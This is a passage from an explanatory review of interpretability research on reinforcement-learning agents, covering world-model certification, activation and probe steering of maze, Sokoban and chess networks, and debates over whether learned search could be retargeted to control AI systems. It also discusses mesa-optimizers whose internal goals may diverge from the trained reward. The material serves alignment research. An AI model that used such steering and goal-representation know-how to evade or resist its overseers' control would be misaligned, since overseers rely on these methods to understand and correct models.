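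Lu and colleagues instead certify one transition at a time. The agent only has to do well on bets about that transition, choosing between exactly r successes and exactly r + 1. For a certified transition, the error is at most

1 / (2(n + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 51, the bound is about 0.043, less than half the original theorem's 0.105. The comparison is slightly unfair because n counts attempts in this proof, so the bets have depth 103. At depth 51, with 25 attempts, the bound is about 0.055.

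The new bound also levels off at about 0.031 as the number of attempts grows, while the original keeps falling towards zero and is lower after about 240 attempts. Certification requires a deterministic agent with a failure rate below one half. Someone must also know the true probability beforehand, or have a good estimate of it, because the procedure checks the agent's choices against it. It is therefore useful for auditing what an agent knows about a familiar environment.

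In an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, Lu and colleagues tested transitions whose true probabilities were between 0.05 and 0.95. With δ = 0.1, 46% passed at n = 25 and 25% at n = 400. With δ = 0.01, 26% passed at n = 25 and 3% at n = 400.

The researchers also ran a maze experiment that comes close to testing whether an agent can reach unrewarded states. The agent explored 625 cells at random for 30,000 steps, built a model and then planned routes to new targets. The researchers placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed certification, and a pen and paper at transitions that had failed. The agent reliably fetched the key and reached the door, but on the pen-and-paper task it kept running into walls and got stuck in loops.

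The agent planned the same way for both tasks, so the accuracy of its model probably explains the difference. The test used a single maze, and the researchers chose the positions after seeing which transitions passed certification. Lu and colleagues make no claim about transitions that fail, because an agent with a good model may still plan badly.

### From knowledge to use

One encouraging implication of the theorems for unrewarded states is that a limited set of goals can determine all the transition probabilities. The four-room house has 32 combinations of room, action and next room, so with 10 thresholds for each, 320 bets would be enough. Together, these bets determine the shortest route to the cellar, even though taking that route doesn't have to be one of them.

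However, every room appears in the full set of bets. If training included every bet, the cellar was a sub-goal, so it is no longer an unrewarded state by the strict definition.

Suppose we leave out every bet that names the cellar. We can still learn from the remaining bets how often going east from the study leads to the kitchen, to the hall or back to the study. If these probabilities add up to 0.3, the robot must end up in the cellar the other 70% of the time. So in principle, what it knows about the other rooms is enough to find the one room that no goal mentioned. With two such rooms, subtraction would give only their combined probability.

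The proofs don't settle whether the robot would go to the cellar, because they don't depend on how the policy works internally. A huge table listing the right first move for every bet would satisfy them without any search process. If someone asked for the shortest route to the cellar and the table had no entry for that request, the robot might do anything.

The original statement of the theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that the agent does well on every goal up to depth n, including new ones. The version that requires only the bets assumes much less, but it doesn't imply success at anything else. *General agents contain world models* cautions that the theorem shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan. Evidence of planning has to come from looking inside trained networks.

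An engineer could recover the transition probabilities from the agent and give them to a separate planner. That would be a legitimate way to find a route to a new state, but the planner would find it rather than the agent. The method would also be impractical for a robot with a camera, which has far too many states. Even the environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state to ask about.

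Richens and colleagues suggest that the theorem may help explain why agents trained on many simple tasks can sometimes do new ones. If the tasks force an agent to learn a world model, the same model could support other goals. This hypothesis is reasonable, but it also assumes that training stores the knowledge in a form the agent can apply to goals it hasn't practised. The network that could reproduce its codebook but not encode from memory shows that this doesn't always happen.

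Even a perfect table of transition probabilities might not be enough if the environment changes. Suppose the heater and the light in the hall always come on together. The robot can plan for any goal in the house without knowing whether the heater switches on the light or the light switches on the heater. But if someone disconnects one of them, the robot needs to know which controls the other. Adapting to a changed environment therefore requires causal knowledge that pursuing new goals in the same environment does not.

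The theorems don't cover most of the agents discussed so far. The contrastive agents in mazes take only a destination as input, so nobody can give them a goal that amounts to a bet on how often an action will succeed. Some newer agents accept goals written as sequences of conditions, and researchers could try the recovery procedure on those.

An agent trained on a single reward takes no goal as input. Its behaviour may still reveal something about its environment, but we can't use these theorems to determine how much. Nayebi points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions its goals never test, such as the one between the two swapped cells on the open grid.

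## Can editing an agent's activations send it somewhere new?

When an agent has no input for a goal, researchers can try to send it somewhere new by changing its activations while it runs. The weights stay the same, so any skill the agent shows after the edit was already in the network. Such edits have drawn a maze agent to many squares where training never placed a reward, though not reliably. They may have changed where the agent expected the reward to be, rather than what it was seeking. In a box-pushing puzzle, edits changed an agent's route but not its final goal.

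### One activation out of 32,768

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained, a network with 3.5 million weights. In training, the agent started at the bottom left of each maze, and the cheese appeared at random within the 5-by-5 area at the top right.

The researchers tested the agent in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. In 5,239 of the test mazes, the cheese lay outside the training area and the route to it split off from the route to the corner. The agent reached the cheese in about 71% of these. So it could already reach many squares where training had never rewarded it, as long as the cheese was there.

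At the fork, the agent was more likely to head for the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers accounted for walking distance. If the agent always took the quickest way to a reward, only walking distance would affect its choice.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. Each position in a grid corresponds roughly to a place in the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in which high values appeared where the cheese was and moved when the cheese moved.

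To test whether the agent uses these channels, they ran it in one maze but replaced the eleven channels' values with ones recorded in another maze. The agent's preferred move at the fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in different places. The channels therefore seem to affect behaviour mainly by carrying information about the cheese's location. They seem to carry some other information too, since the preferred move sometimes changed even when the location was the same.

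A broader measure showed a smaller difference. Averaged over every square in 30 mazes, the swap changed the agent's action probabilities by 0.88% when the cheese was in the same place and by 1.26% when it was in a random place. An average like this can hide large changes at a few important forks.

The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at a position they chose, and kept it there while the agent moved. The agent often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. They had picked 5.5 by trying different strengths in one maze.

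To measure the effect across whole mazes, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. The score for a target t steps away is

(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t),

where p₁ is the probability that the agent makes the correct first move, p₂ the probability that it makes the correct second move, and so on along the shortest path. This is a kind of average probability per step. An agent that chose evenly among its five actions would score 0.2.

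In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average score was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55, and 0.695 when the researchers set one activation in each of the eleven channels to +1.0. These scores are average probabilities per step, not success rates. With a score of 0.647, the chance of walking 20 steps to a target without a wrong or wasted move is 0.647^20, or about 1 in 6,000. With 0.695, it is about 1 in 1,400. The agent would reach the target more often than that, because it can still arrive after pauses and wrong turns.

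Mini and colleagues show the unedited network's scores on a map but don't give their average, so we can't tell from the two averages how much the edits added. The unedited agent already scores well for squares near its usual route. A separate plot of scores with and without editing shows that editing raised the average score at every distance from that route.

### Squares that resist

The edit works less well the farther a target is from the path to the top-right corner. One of the researchers gave rough estimates, based on impressions rather than measurements, in comments on the team's earlier post, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023). The researcher guessed that editing about eleven activations would send the agent to the top left of the largest mazes half the time, but to the bottom right only about 14% of the time.

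One likely reason is that the edit adds a new attraction without removing the old one. The agent still tends to head for the top-right corner, so to reach a distant square it must leave that route and stay off it.

The agent also responds less to real cheese when the cheese is far from the corner, so an edit that imitates cheese will have less effect there too. Cheese was always near the corner in training, so the agent never practiced following it to other parts of the maze. When the researchers copied in channels from mazes with cheese at the bottom right, the agent usually still went to the top right.

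Moving the real cheese to the target worked better than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network also tracks the cheese in ways they had not found. Real cheese affects every channel that tracks it, whereas editing eleven channels leaves the others as they would be in an empty maze. But the edit's one large number is a crude copy of the pattern that real cheese produces, which could explain part of the gap. Copying the eleven channels' activations from the same maze with real cheese at the target would test this. If the agent then did as well as it does with real cheese, the gap would be due to the crudeness of the original edits.

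### Adding and subtracting tendencies

Mini and colleagues also edited all the activations in the layer at once, using steering vectors. To make a "cheese vector", they recorded the activations at the start of a maze with the cheese present, then without it, and subtracted the second set from the first. If a layer had only two activations, (4, 1) with cheese and (1, 1) without, the cheese vector would be (3, 0). Subtracting it from activations of (5, 2) later in the maze would give (2, 2).

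In tests on 100 mazes, subtracting the cheese vector made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese. In many mazes it behaved just as it did when there was no cheese, though in a few it did not. A vector from one maze also worked in others if their cheese was within about two squares of the same position. Adding the vector did not change how often the agent went for the cheese.

Turner, who supervised the project, made a second vector from the difference in the agent's activations between two versions of a maze, one of which had an extra passage leading up to the extreme top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the agent more strongly to that corner, often in other mazes too. Subtracting it did not keep the agent away. Combining the two vectors made the agent ignore the cheese and go to the corner. At 20 times the normal strength, the agent's choices stopped making sense.

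The cheese vector also worked on the other networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained, except where the agent rarely or never went out of its way for cheese. But these vectors only strengthen or weaken tendencies the agent already has. Unlike the edit to channel 55, they don't let an engineer pick a square. (Researchers have since used similar vectors to steer language models.)

An agent with several targets may track them all through the same channels. In Heist, another Procgen game, the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to reach a gem. In a network trained on this game, the same channels responded to all of these objects, but at different strengths. In a maze without locks, where the agent could go to any object first, it chose the blue key 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it choose the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting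 5.8 made it choose the red key, but only 52% of the time.

The activations in this network normally rise as the agent collects keys, so adding to them may imitate a later stage of the game. The edit changed which object the agent went to first, but it didn't add a new destination, because all four objects were already targets in training.

### A false belief or a new goal?

Channel 55 normally shows where the cheese is. A high value somewhere else may therefore give the agent false information and leave its goal unchanged. If someone convinced the robot that the kitchen was at the other end of the house, it would walk to the cellar, but it would still be looking for the kitchen. ("Belief" here just means information about the world that guides the agent's actions.)

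A commenter on the team's earlier post raised this objection. One of the researchers replied that any motivation is made up of mechanical parts like this channel, so changing where the agent believes the cheese is is one way of changing its cheese-seeking. A further comment was that false beliefs would be a poor way to control a more capable agent, because it is hard to know, for example, which false belief would make an agent put the red balls in the blue basket. The researcher largely agreed, and said that control was not the main aim of the work.

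Most of the evidence fits the false-belief reading. The eleven channels track the cheese's position, and subtracting the cheese vector usually has the same effect as hiding the cheese. This reading could also explain why adding the vector does nothing, since the agent can already see the cheese. Even the top-right vector might encode a belief, because it comes from two mazes with different walls. Adding it could make the agent believe there is an open passage to the corner.

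But this network may not distinguish beliefs from goals. In training, the agent used the cheese's location only to go there, so it didn't need separate records of where the cheese was and where to go.

To separate the two, we could train an agent that uses the cheese's location in more than one way. Each maze would have a coloured border, and the agent would earn a reward for reaching the cheese when the border is green and for getting as far from the cheese as possible when it is red. After training, we would find the channels that track the cheese and put a high value in them at some other square.

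| Border | If the edit changes the believed location of the cheese | If the edit changes the target |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Agent goes to the edited square | Agent goes to the edited square |
| Red | Agent moves away from the edited square | Agent goes to the edited square |

Only the mazes with red borders distinguish the two explanations. Another test would be to make an edit meant to change the goal from cheese to a gem, then move the gem. An agent with the new goal should follow the gem, while one that merely expects cheese at the gem's old position should keep going there.

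If we only want the agent to go to a certain square, giving it a false belief about where the cheese is may be enough. This would still show that the agent can navigate to places where training never rewarded it. But the method only works for states that the agent can mistake for one it already seeks, so we couldn't use it to make the agent avoid a room or visit two places in a particular order.

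### An agent with a separate goal input

An agent that has a separate input for its goal is easier to redirect. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) first trained a network to track its position from its own movements. Some of its units developed regular activity patterns like those of grid cells, neurons thought to help mammals navigate. Together, the units' activations encoded the agent's current position.

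The researchers built this network into an agent that had to find an unmarked goal in a square arena 2.5 metres on each side. When the agent reached the goal, the system stored the position code for that spot and gave it to the policy as an extra input. The system then moved the agent to a random place, from which it usually went straight back to the goal.

Banino and colleagues then replaced the stored code with the code for a random location with no goal. The agent took a direct path to that location and circled it. Rats behave similarly in a water maze after an experimenter removes the hidden platform they have learned to find.

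This worked more cleanly than the edit to channel 55, probably because the agent had been trained with goal codes from all over the arena, which made the false code an ordinary input, and because it needed the code to perform well. When Banino and colleagues trained an agent without the goal code, its score dropped to that of a standard agent with no position code.

However, the experiment provides little evidence about unrewarded states. The goal moved to a random position in every episode, so training had probably rewarded the agent in every part of the arena, though with different floors and landmarks. The experiment also doesn't settle the question about beliefs, because the code records where the agent last found the goal, and replacing it is like giving the agent a false memory.

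Another of their experiments did involve places the agent had never been. In one maze, the shortest corridors to the goal were closed at both ends throughout training. When the researchers opened them, the agent took the shortcut, while the comparison agents kept using the longer route. The corridors were as unfamiliar as the locked attic, but they led to a familiar goal, and the researchers never directed the agent to stop inside one.

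### Steering a route in Sokoban

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. This makes Sokoban a common test of planning.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that played on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes and four targets. It was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a type of model-free agent from 2019. Its network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory from one step to the next. This agent had three layers and updated its memory three times before each move. Each layer's memory held 32 numbers for every square of the board.

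The researchers trained linear probes to predict from these 32 numbers what would happen on a square later in the game. One set predicted the direction in which the agent would next step onto the square. Another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off the square. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. The probes did far better than similar probes that were given only the board, so the network held information about its future moves that wasn't easy to read from the board.

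A probe has 32 weights, w, for each possible answer, and it picks the answer with the highest weighted total of the activations, g. To steer the agent, Bush and colleagues added the weights for the answer they wanted to the activations for that square:

g′ = g + w.

This raises the total for that answer by w · w, the sum of the squared weights, which is always positive.

The researchers tested the method on 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and on another 200 in which it could push one of the boxes along a short or a long route. Each set had 25 designs, each in eight rotated or mirrored versions. Without an edit, the agent took the short route. The edit added the vector for "never" to the squares on the short route and the vector for the desired direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved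 the level by the long route.

The baseline used vectors from untrained probes with random weights, scaled to about the same size. The table shows the success rate for edits to each layer, averaged over five probes.

| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probes | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's path, random probes | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, trained probes | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
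| Box's route, random probes | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The trained probes did much better on average, but the results for random probes varied widely. For the agent's path, the standard deviation for random probes was more than 30 percentage points in every layer, so some random vectors must have worked quite often. Disturbing the activations along the short route may sometimes be enough to send the agent the other way. The difference between trained and random probes is clearest for box routes in the third layer, where random vectors almost never worked.

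The experiment shows that the agent uses the information the probes found. The agent passed through squares it would otherwise have avoided, but every successful run still ended with all the boxes on targets, which is what training rewarded.

A stricter test would be to make the agent push a box to an ordinary square and leave it there. The scoring in these experiments would have counted that as a failure. *Searching for Goals*, a study of a different agent, calls retargeting infeasible in Sokoban.

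### Why a good probe may steer badly

A probe may detect information that the network doesn't use. Suppose a network stores "the agent will turn right" in two places, and only one of them affects its choice of action. A probe trained on the other place could be perfectly accurate, but adding the probe's vector to the activations there wouldn't change what the agent does.

Bush and colleagues found a possible example in another set of 200 levels. Each had a box next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and pushing the box onto that target blocked the corridor and made the level unsolvable. Without an edit, the agent solved none of these levels when it started moving right away, but it solved most of them when it had a few extra steps of computation first.

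Adding a layer-2 vector for the agent's own path often led the agent to keep the corridor clear and solve the level. Adding a layer-2 vector for pushing the box aside worked no better than a random vector, even though probes in that layer predicted box movements well. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network updates its box routes in layer 3. If so, that layer might undo an edit made in layer 2.

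The strength of an edit matters too. A weak edit may not change the agent's plan, while a very strong one pushes the activations outside their normal range. In the levels with two routes, adding vectors at more squares along the long route helped when the edits were weak but hurt when they were strong.

*Searching for Goals* describes a more direct attempt to retarget an agent in Craftax, a game where players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters, and earn rewards for a long list of achievements. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights. Linear probes on its activations predicted with high accuracy which goals it would pursue, but so did probes that saw only the game state and the agent's inventory. A probe can also be accurate, then, because the agent's situation makes its next goal obvious. Using the activation probes' weights as steering vectors did not make the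 agent pursue other goals.

The negative result applies only to these probes and this way of steering, because the network might represent its goals in a form that a linear probe can't find. Copying a small share of weights from retrained versions of the agent did change what it pursued, though this required further training. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, another write-up of the experiment, concludes that the agent has "partially-retargetable goal-specific reflexes" and finds no long-range reasoning that could be redirected toward a new goal.

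Training an agent so that the same scene can call for different actions helps in finding its goal with a probe. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* describes a design like this, in which the agent always chooses between a purple key, a blue key and a key of some other colour. Training alternates between periods when the purple key earns a high reward and the others a low one, and periods when the blue key earns the high reward. The scene alone doesn't show which key is currently worth more, so a probe that could tell from the activations would have found information that isn't in the scene.

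A weakness of this design is that the agent keeps learning as the rewards alternate, so its preference could be stored in its weights, with no activation that switches it from one key to another. If there were such an activation, the third key would make a useful test because it earned only a low reward in both phases. An edit that reliably sent the agent there would do more than switch between its two trained goals.

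## Do trained networks contain a search process that works for any goal?

The edits to the Sokoban agent changed its route but not its goal. If a network stored its goal separately from its search process, an engineer could replace the goal without changing the process. Researchers have found what look like search processes in several trained networks. Each works for many goals of one kind, such as reaching any point in a maze from any other, but the experiments don't show any of them working for a different kind of goal.

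### The argument for general-purpose search

Some researchers expect training to produce search processes that accept almost any goal, for reasons Wentworth (2022) sets out in *What's General-Purpose Search*. Such a process turns a goal into a plan, and it can work on part of the problem at a time instead of inventing complete plans and discarding the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store may start with the tightest constraint, a full calendar, and pick a shop only after finding a free hour. Similarly, route-finding programs plan a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle by finding routes to places along the way, such as Sacramento, and building on those, rather than by comparing complete routes.

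Such smaller problems are a large part of the argument. Suppose someone locks the cellar in the four-room house and leaves the key in the kitchen. To get from the hall to the cellar, the robot must first go the other way and fetch the key. A search process that can only plan routes to the cellar can't plan the trip to the kitchen, but one that accepts any room as its goal can call itself once for the kitchen and once for the cellar. So an agent may benefit from a search process that accepts other goals even if training rewards it for only one outcome.

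Search also needs heuristics, which are rules of thumb about where to look first. If every goal needed its own heuristics, a general search process would be slow at new goals. Wentworth argues that many heuristics depend on the environment and hardly at all on the goal. For example, a person with little free time benefits from checking the calendar first when planning either a meeting or a holiday. Ignoring some of a problem's constraints is one way to produce such heuristics. Ignoring the walls of a maze gives the straight-line distance, which helps guide the search between many pairs of points.

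Training is more likely to find a solution that needs fewer weights, because the remaining weights can vary more without doing harm, so more versions of the network implement that solution. If the training tasks are varied enough, a single reusable search process should need fewer weights than a separate routine for each task.

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, also from 2022, Wentworth proposes using such a process to control an AI system. Engineers would find the search process and the network's internal representation of the goal they want, then make that representation the search's target. They would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence.

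### Objections and replies

One reader of Wentworth's argument found the part about smaller problems persuasive but rejected the part about compactness. Training usually penalises large weights, but small weights don't necessarily give a network a short description. The reader argued that if training found compact solutions, engineers should be able to shrink a language model such as GPT-3 by a factor of 10 to 100, but performance dropped sharply beyond a factor of about two. Another commenter replied that a network is already a very broad solution if half of all possible changes to its weights make no difference. Those harmless changes may involve many weights at once, in which case engineers couldn't just delete half of the weights.

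The first reader also thought that recursion favours search only in recurrent networks, which can run the same weights repeatedly. A transformer sends its input through each layer once, so it might need a separate copy of the search process for each level of sub-problems.

The most important objection to retargeting is that the useful heuristics may be specific to the old goal. A commenter on Wentworth's retargeting proposal gave the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with a lot of specialised knowledge. If someone wanted Stockfish to maximise the largest number of pawns it ever has, its rules for judging who is winning would be little use, and its tables of solved endgames would probably need recomputing. The commenter expects specialised knowledge to multiply the speed of a search, so training would strongly favour it over a general method.

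Rohin Shah, who led one of the studies of goal misgeneralisation, argues that a network that can perform 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans, so most of its computation must go into choosing which few plans to consider. The robot's network might come up with ten plans, all of them routes to the kitchen, and pick the shortest. If an engineer changed the final choice to favour plans that end in the cellar, the network would still have only those ten routes to choose from.

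Wentworth replies that the process could include a general method for producing heuristics, such as ignoring constraints, and that this method would also work for the new goal. Another commenter adds that a system able to do most human work must already cope with many unfamiliar tasks, so it would probably pursue a new goal well enough, though less efficiently than the old one.

Shah also asked what retargeting would mean for an agent that keeps giving its search new sub-goals, since replacing all of them would cripple it. Wentworth answered that only the outermost goal should change. In the house with the locked cellar, the engineer would replace "cellar" and let the process still generate sub-goals such as fetching a key. Shah accepted that a network could be built like this, but still expected trained systems to rely more on specialised knowledge and less on search.

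Shah and Wentworth also disagreed about whether an adult human could be retargeted. Shah doubted that anyone could do it easily, even with a full understanding of the brain and the ability to edit it. Wentworth thought it would basically work, although the result would be quite unlike a normal person. Wentworth's example is a colleague whose many one-off tasks included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice and shipping books abroad by Christmas. The example shows that people can plan for goals that others give them. But people usually take on such tasks because of something they already want, such as keeping their job, so it is weaker evidence that anyone could replace a person's outermost goal.

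One researcher who studied the maze agent thought that deep convolutional networks represent search so awkwardly that the agent couldn't have learned it without a considerable change of design. These networks apply the same small grids of weights, called kernels, at every position of an image, so each layer moves information only a short distance. A recurrent network can repeat its layers to move information further, and the best-understood example of learned planning is a network that is both convolutional and recurrent.

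### Four tests

Wentworth defines search by what it achieves rather than how it works, which makes the definition easy to satisfy. The successor table takes in any reward and returns good actions, though it only looks up the results of earlier wandering. One commenter pointed out that even the standard formula for fitting a line to data might count. Four further tests help to decide whether a network contains something an engineer could retarget:

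- The goal enters the network at a place that the engineer can identify.
- One mechanism serves different goals, instead of a separate mechanism for each.
- The engineer can substitute a new kind of goal, such as "avoid this room" for an agent trained to reach rooms.
- The mechanism works beyond its training domain, for example in much larger mazes.

A network can do well on some of these and badly on others. The ability to take a new kind of goal matters most here, because a network may need only an incorrect representation of the reward's location to reach another instance of the old goal.

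### How a Sokoban network plans

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a network of the same design as the one Bush and colleagues had steered with probes. Its memory consists of 96 channels, each with one number for every square of the board. The researchers inspected them all by eye and found that 59, which they call path channels, directly recorded the network's plan. In one of them, a high number on a square means that the network plans to push a box to the right from there.

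Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and others cover moves up to about fifty steps ahead. The network can therefore plan to push one box rightward across a square and later push another downward across the same square. The later push stays in the long-term channel until the earlier one is done.

To test whether the network relies on these channels, the researchers erased the values the channels had carried over from the previous step. The network could still recompute those values from the current picture and the other channels. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels the network solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Part of that gap could have come from erasing more channels, so the researchers also erased a random 37 of the path channels, which lowered the share by 41.3%.

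They then edited the channels to make the agent take a different action than it would have chosen. Edits to the box channels worked 86.3% of the time, and edits based on a probe for box movements worked 82.5% of the time. For the agent's own movements, channel edits worked 53.2% of the time and probe-based edits 20.7%. The channels for the agent's path matter only when it isn't pushing a box, and the researchers didn't restrict the test to those moments. They think the probes did worse because they also put weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan.

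The network's kernels show how it builds the plan. Suppose a box is in column 2 of an open row and its target is in column 6. The box has to move right from columns 2, 3, 4 and 5. In a simplified version of the process, some kernels respond to the box by marking column 2 in the "right" channel, and others respond to the target by marking column 5. Another kernel extends the path forwards from column 2 to column 3, and its mirror image extends the other path backwards from column 5 to column 4. The two paths now form a complete route.

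Weaker kernels let a path turn by passing activity between channels, for example from "right" to "down". Because these kernels are weaker, the plan normally goes straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative numbers, which the same kernels spread back along the path, erasing it. In one level, the path starting from the target went past a turning and ran into a wall. The negative numbers weakened the path as far back as the turning, and the network then tried the other branch and found the solution. When the researchers made the numbers at the wall positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall.

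If two routes lead from the same box, channels for different directions suppress one another on the box's square until only the strongest remains active. The researchers confirmed this by cutting the connections between the "down" and "right" channels, which left both routes active. This mechanism appeared after 19 million of 2 billion training steps. Four other networks that the researchers trained independently had similar path channels and kernels.

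Unlike the successor table, this process builds routes it hasn't stored, drops those that fail and chooses between those that remain. Its kernels encode which square a push in each direction leads to, so it also contains a partial world model, although nobody trained it to predict anything about the board.

### Larger boards

The network trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer wall. In larger levels, its path activations fade after 10 to 15 squares, so it never connects boxes to distant targets. After Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights of the kernels that maintain and update the plan, the network solved a 40-by-40 level. They give the factor as 1.4 in their main text, but report in a more detailed account that 1.2 solved the level and 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop. In a family of zigzag levels, the unedited network solved sizes up to 15 by 15, and a factor of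 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25.

The network's final layers accept only boards of the training size, so on larger boards a small probe, trained to predict the next move, replaces them. The success therefore depends partly on the probe. But the network learned the kernels that build the route on small boards, and rescaling them added no information about large ones. This is good evidence that the planning mechanism works beyond its training domain, as long as the game stays the same.

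### Can the Sokoban network take another goal?

Taufeeque and colleagues say they have found a mesa-optimizer, a network that pursues a goal through internal search or reasoning. The prefix "mesa" distinguishes the network from the training process, which is also an optimizer. Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced the term in 2019 because such a network's goal might differ from the one its designers rewarded.

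Taufeeque and colleagues cite the path activations as evidence of a goal. Positive activity spreads from the targets and negative activity from obstacles, and the network chooses the strongest path, somewhat as an agent might choose the action with the highest value. But the activations don't match the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 for every step. The network usually picks short routes because they connect first.

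The researchers showed this by starting the network with two unfinished routes in its memory, one that would take 13 steps and one that would take 7. When both routes had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. When the long route had three squares left and the short one had two, it chose the short one. The network's process favoured whichever route it could complete sooner, even though training rewarded the shorter solution.

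Calling the network a mesa-optimizer is reasonable if the term only requires building plans towards some outcome and choosing between them. Retargeting would also require the outcome to be separable from the planning. The targets' locations do enter at identifiable places, through kernels that respond to their colour and channels that track them. The same mechanism also handles every box and every arrangement of targets. But these kernels start one end of each path at a box and the other at a target, so the goal of putting boxes on targets is partly built into the planning.

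An engineer could try to change the network's internal representation so that it marks an ordinary square as a target. If the agent then pushed a box there and left it, it would have reached a state that training didn't reward. But as with the maze agent's cheese channel, the simplest explanation would be that the network represented the target's location incorrectly. It is much less clear what input would make the agent keep two boxes apart or leave every target empty, and all the experiments above kept the original goal.

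The channels for the agent's own path may be a better place to test this. They have their own kernels, which find routes from the agent to a box. Someone could start such a path at an empty corner and see whether the agent walks there and stays. The rest of the network might interfere, since the researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the channels and don't know how the network decides when to switch between boxes.

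### A maze network that fills in dead ends

The Sokoban work grew out of a smaller experiment with a recurrent convolutional network that had learned to draw the route between two marked points in a maze. The network trained on 9-by-9 mazes, and the researcher then watched its output develop on a 33-by-33 maze.

The network seemed to use a method called dead-end filling. It gives dead ends a negative mark and the two end points a positive one, and spreads these marks along the corridors. At a junction, a mark moves on only after marks have arrived along all but one of the corridors. If all of these marks are negative, the junction can't be on the route, so a negative mark continues along the remaining corridor. If one is positive, a positive mark continues. When the marks have filled the maze, only the route between the two points is positive.

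The network receives the end points as coloured squares in the picture, and the same procedure can connect any two of them. It also seems to work in mazes much larger than those in training, although this interpretation is based on the network's output, not on a study of its weights.

The mazes had no loops, so only one route joined any two points and the network never had to compare routes. In a maze with a loop, the procedure would stall at some junctions, because marks would never arrive along enough of their corridors. The procedure also can't accept an instruction to avoid a certain square or to visit three places in order. An engineer could get it to visit the places in order by running the network once for each stretch of the route, but then the engineer would be choosing the sub-goals.

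### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether the network looks ahead by itself when the search program is switched off. The network is a 15-layer transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares.

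Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that this network solved and a weaker one didn't. In each puzzle, the player makes the first move, the opponent replies, and the player makes the third move. They ran the network on a slightly altered position, copied the activations for one square into its run on the original position, and measured how much this lowered its probability of choosing the correct first move.

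The square where the piece would land on the third move was unusually important. Copying that square's activations in one of the middle layers lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Copying those of the most important of the 61 squares not otherwise involved lowered the log odds by only 0.55.

Some of this information travels through attention heads, the components that transformers use to move information between positions. One head in this network often carried it from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting the strength of that single link to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, a much larger effect than setting the head's other 4,095 links to zero together. A probe could also predict the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind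 of probe on a network with random weights.

This is strong evidence that the network looks ahead along one line of play. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines, which they consider necessary for search.

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied positions in which the network gave two first moves about the same probability. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to choose the other line, which suggests it weighs both. Cruz also found traces of the fifth move and, more weakly, the seventh. The same attention head carried information back from these later moves, so the mechanism doesn't seem specific to one distance. Cruz can't say whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

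Some of this machinery might be useful for other goals in chess. The network has heads that link each square to the squares a knight could reach from it, and others that do the same for bishops and rooks. A player trying to lose as many pieces as possible would still need to know how a knight moves. Other parts seem more closely tied to winning. Cruz found that the head carrying information back matters more in positions that lead to checkmate, while another head matters more in other positions. This is consistent with both sides of the argument about heuristics, since a single network can contain some heuristics that depend only on the rules and others that depend on the goal.

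The network has no input for a goal, so retargeting it would require finding the goal inside it. Even then, changing the look-ahead might not be enough. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move each layer would give if the later layers contributed nothing. They found 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer gave the right move but the final layer gave a different one. Many of the lost solutions were sacrifices or quick checkmates. The look-ahead mechanism was still working in these puzzles, but the late layers favoured safer moves.

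When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a more general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same edit led it to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved. So a network can compute a good plan and then not follow it. If an engineer gave the look-ahead a new goal, the late layers might still favor moves that are safe under the old one.

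### Transformers that learn to search a graph

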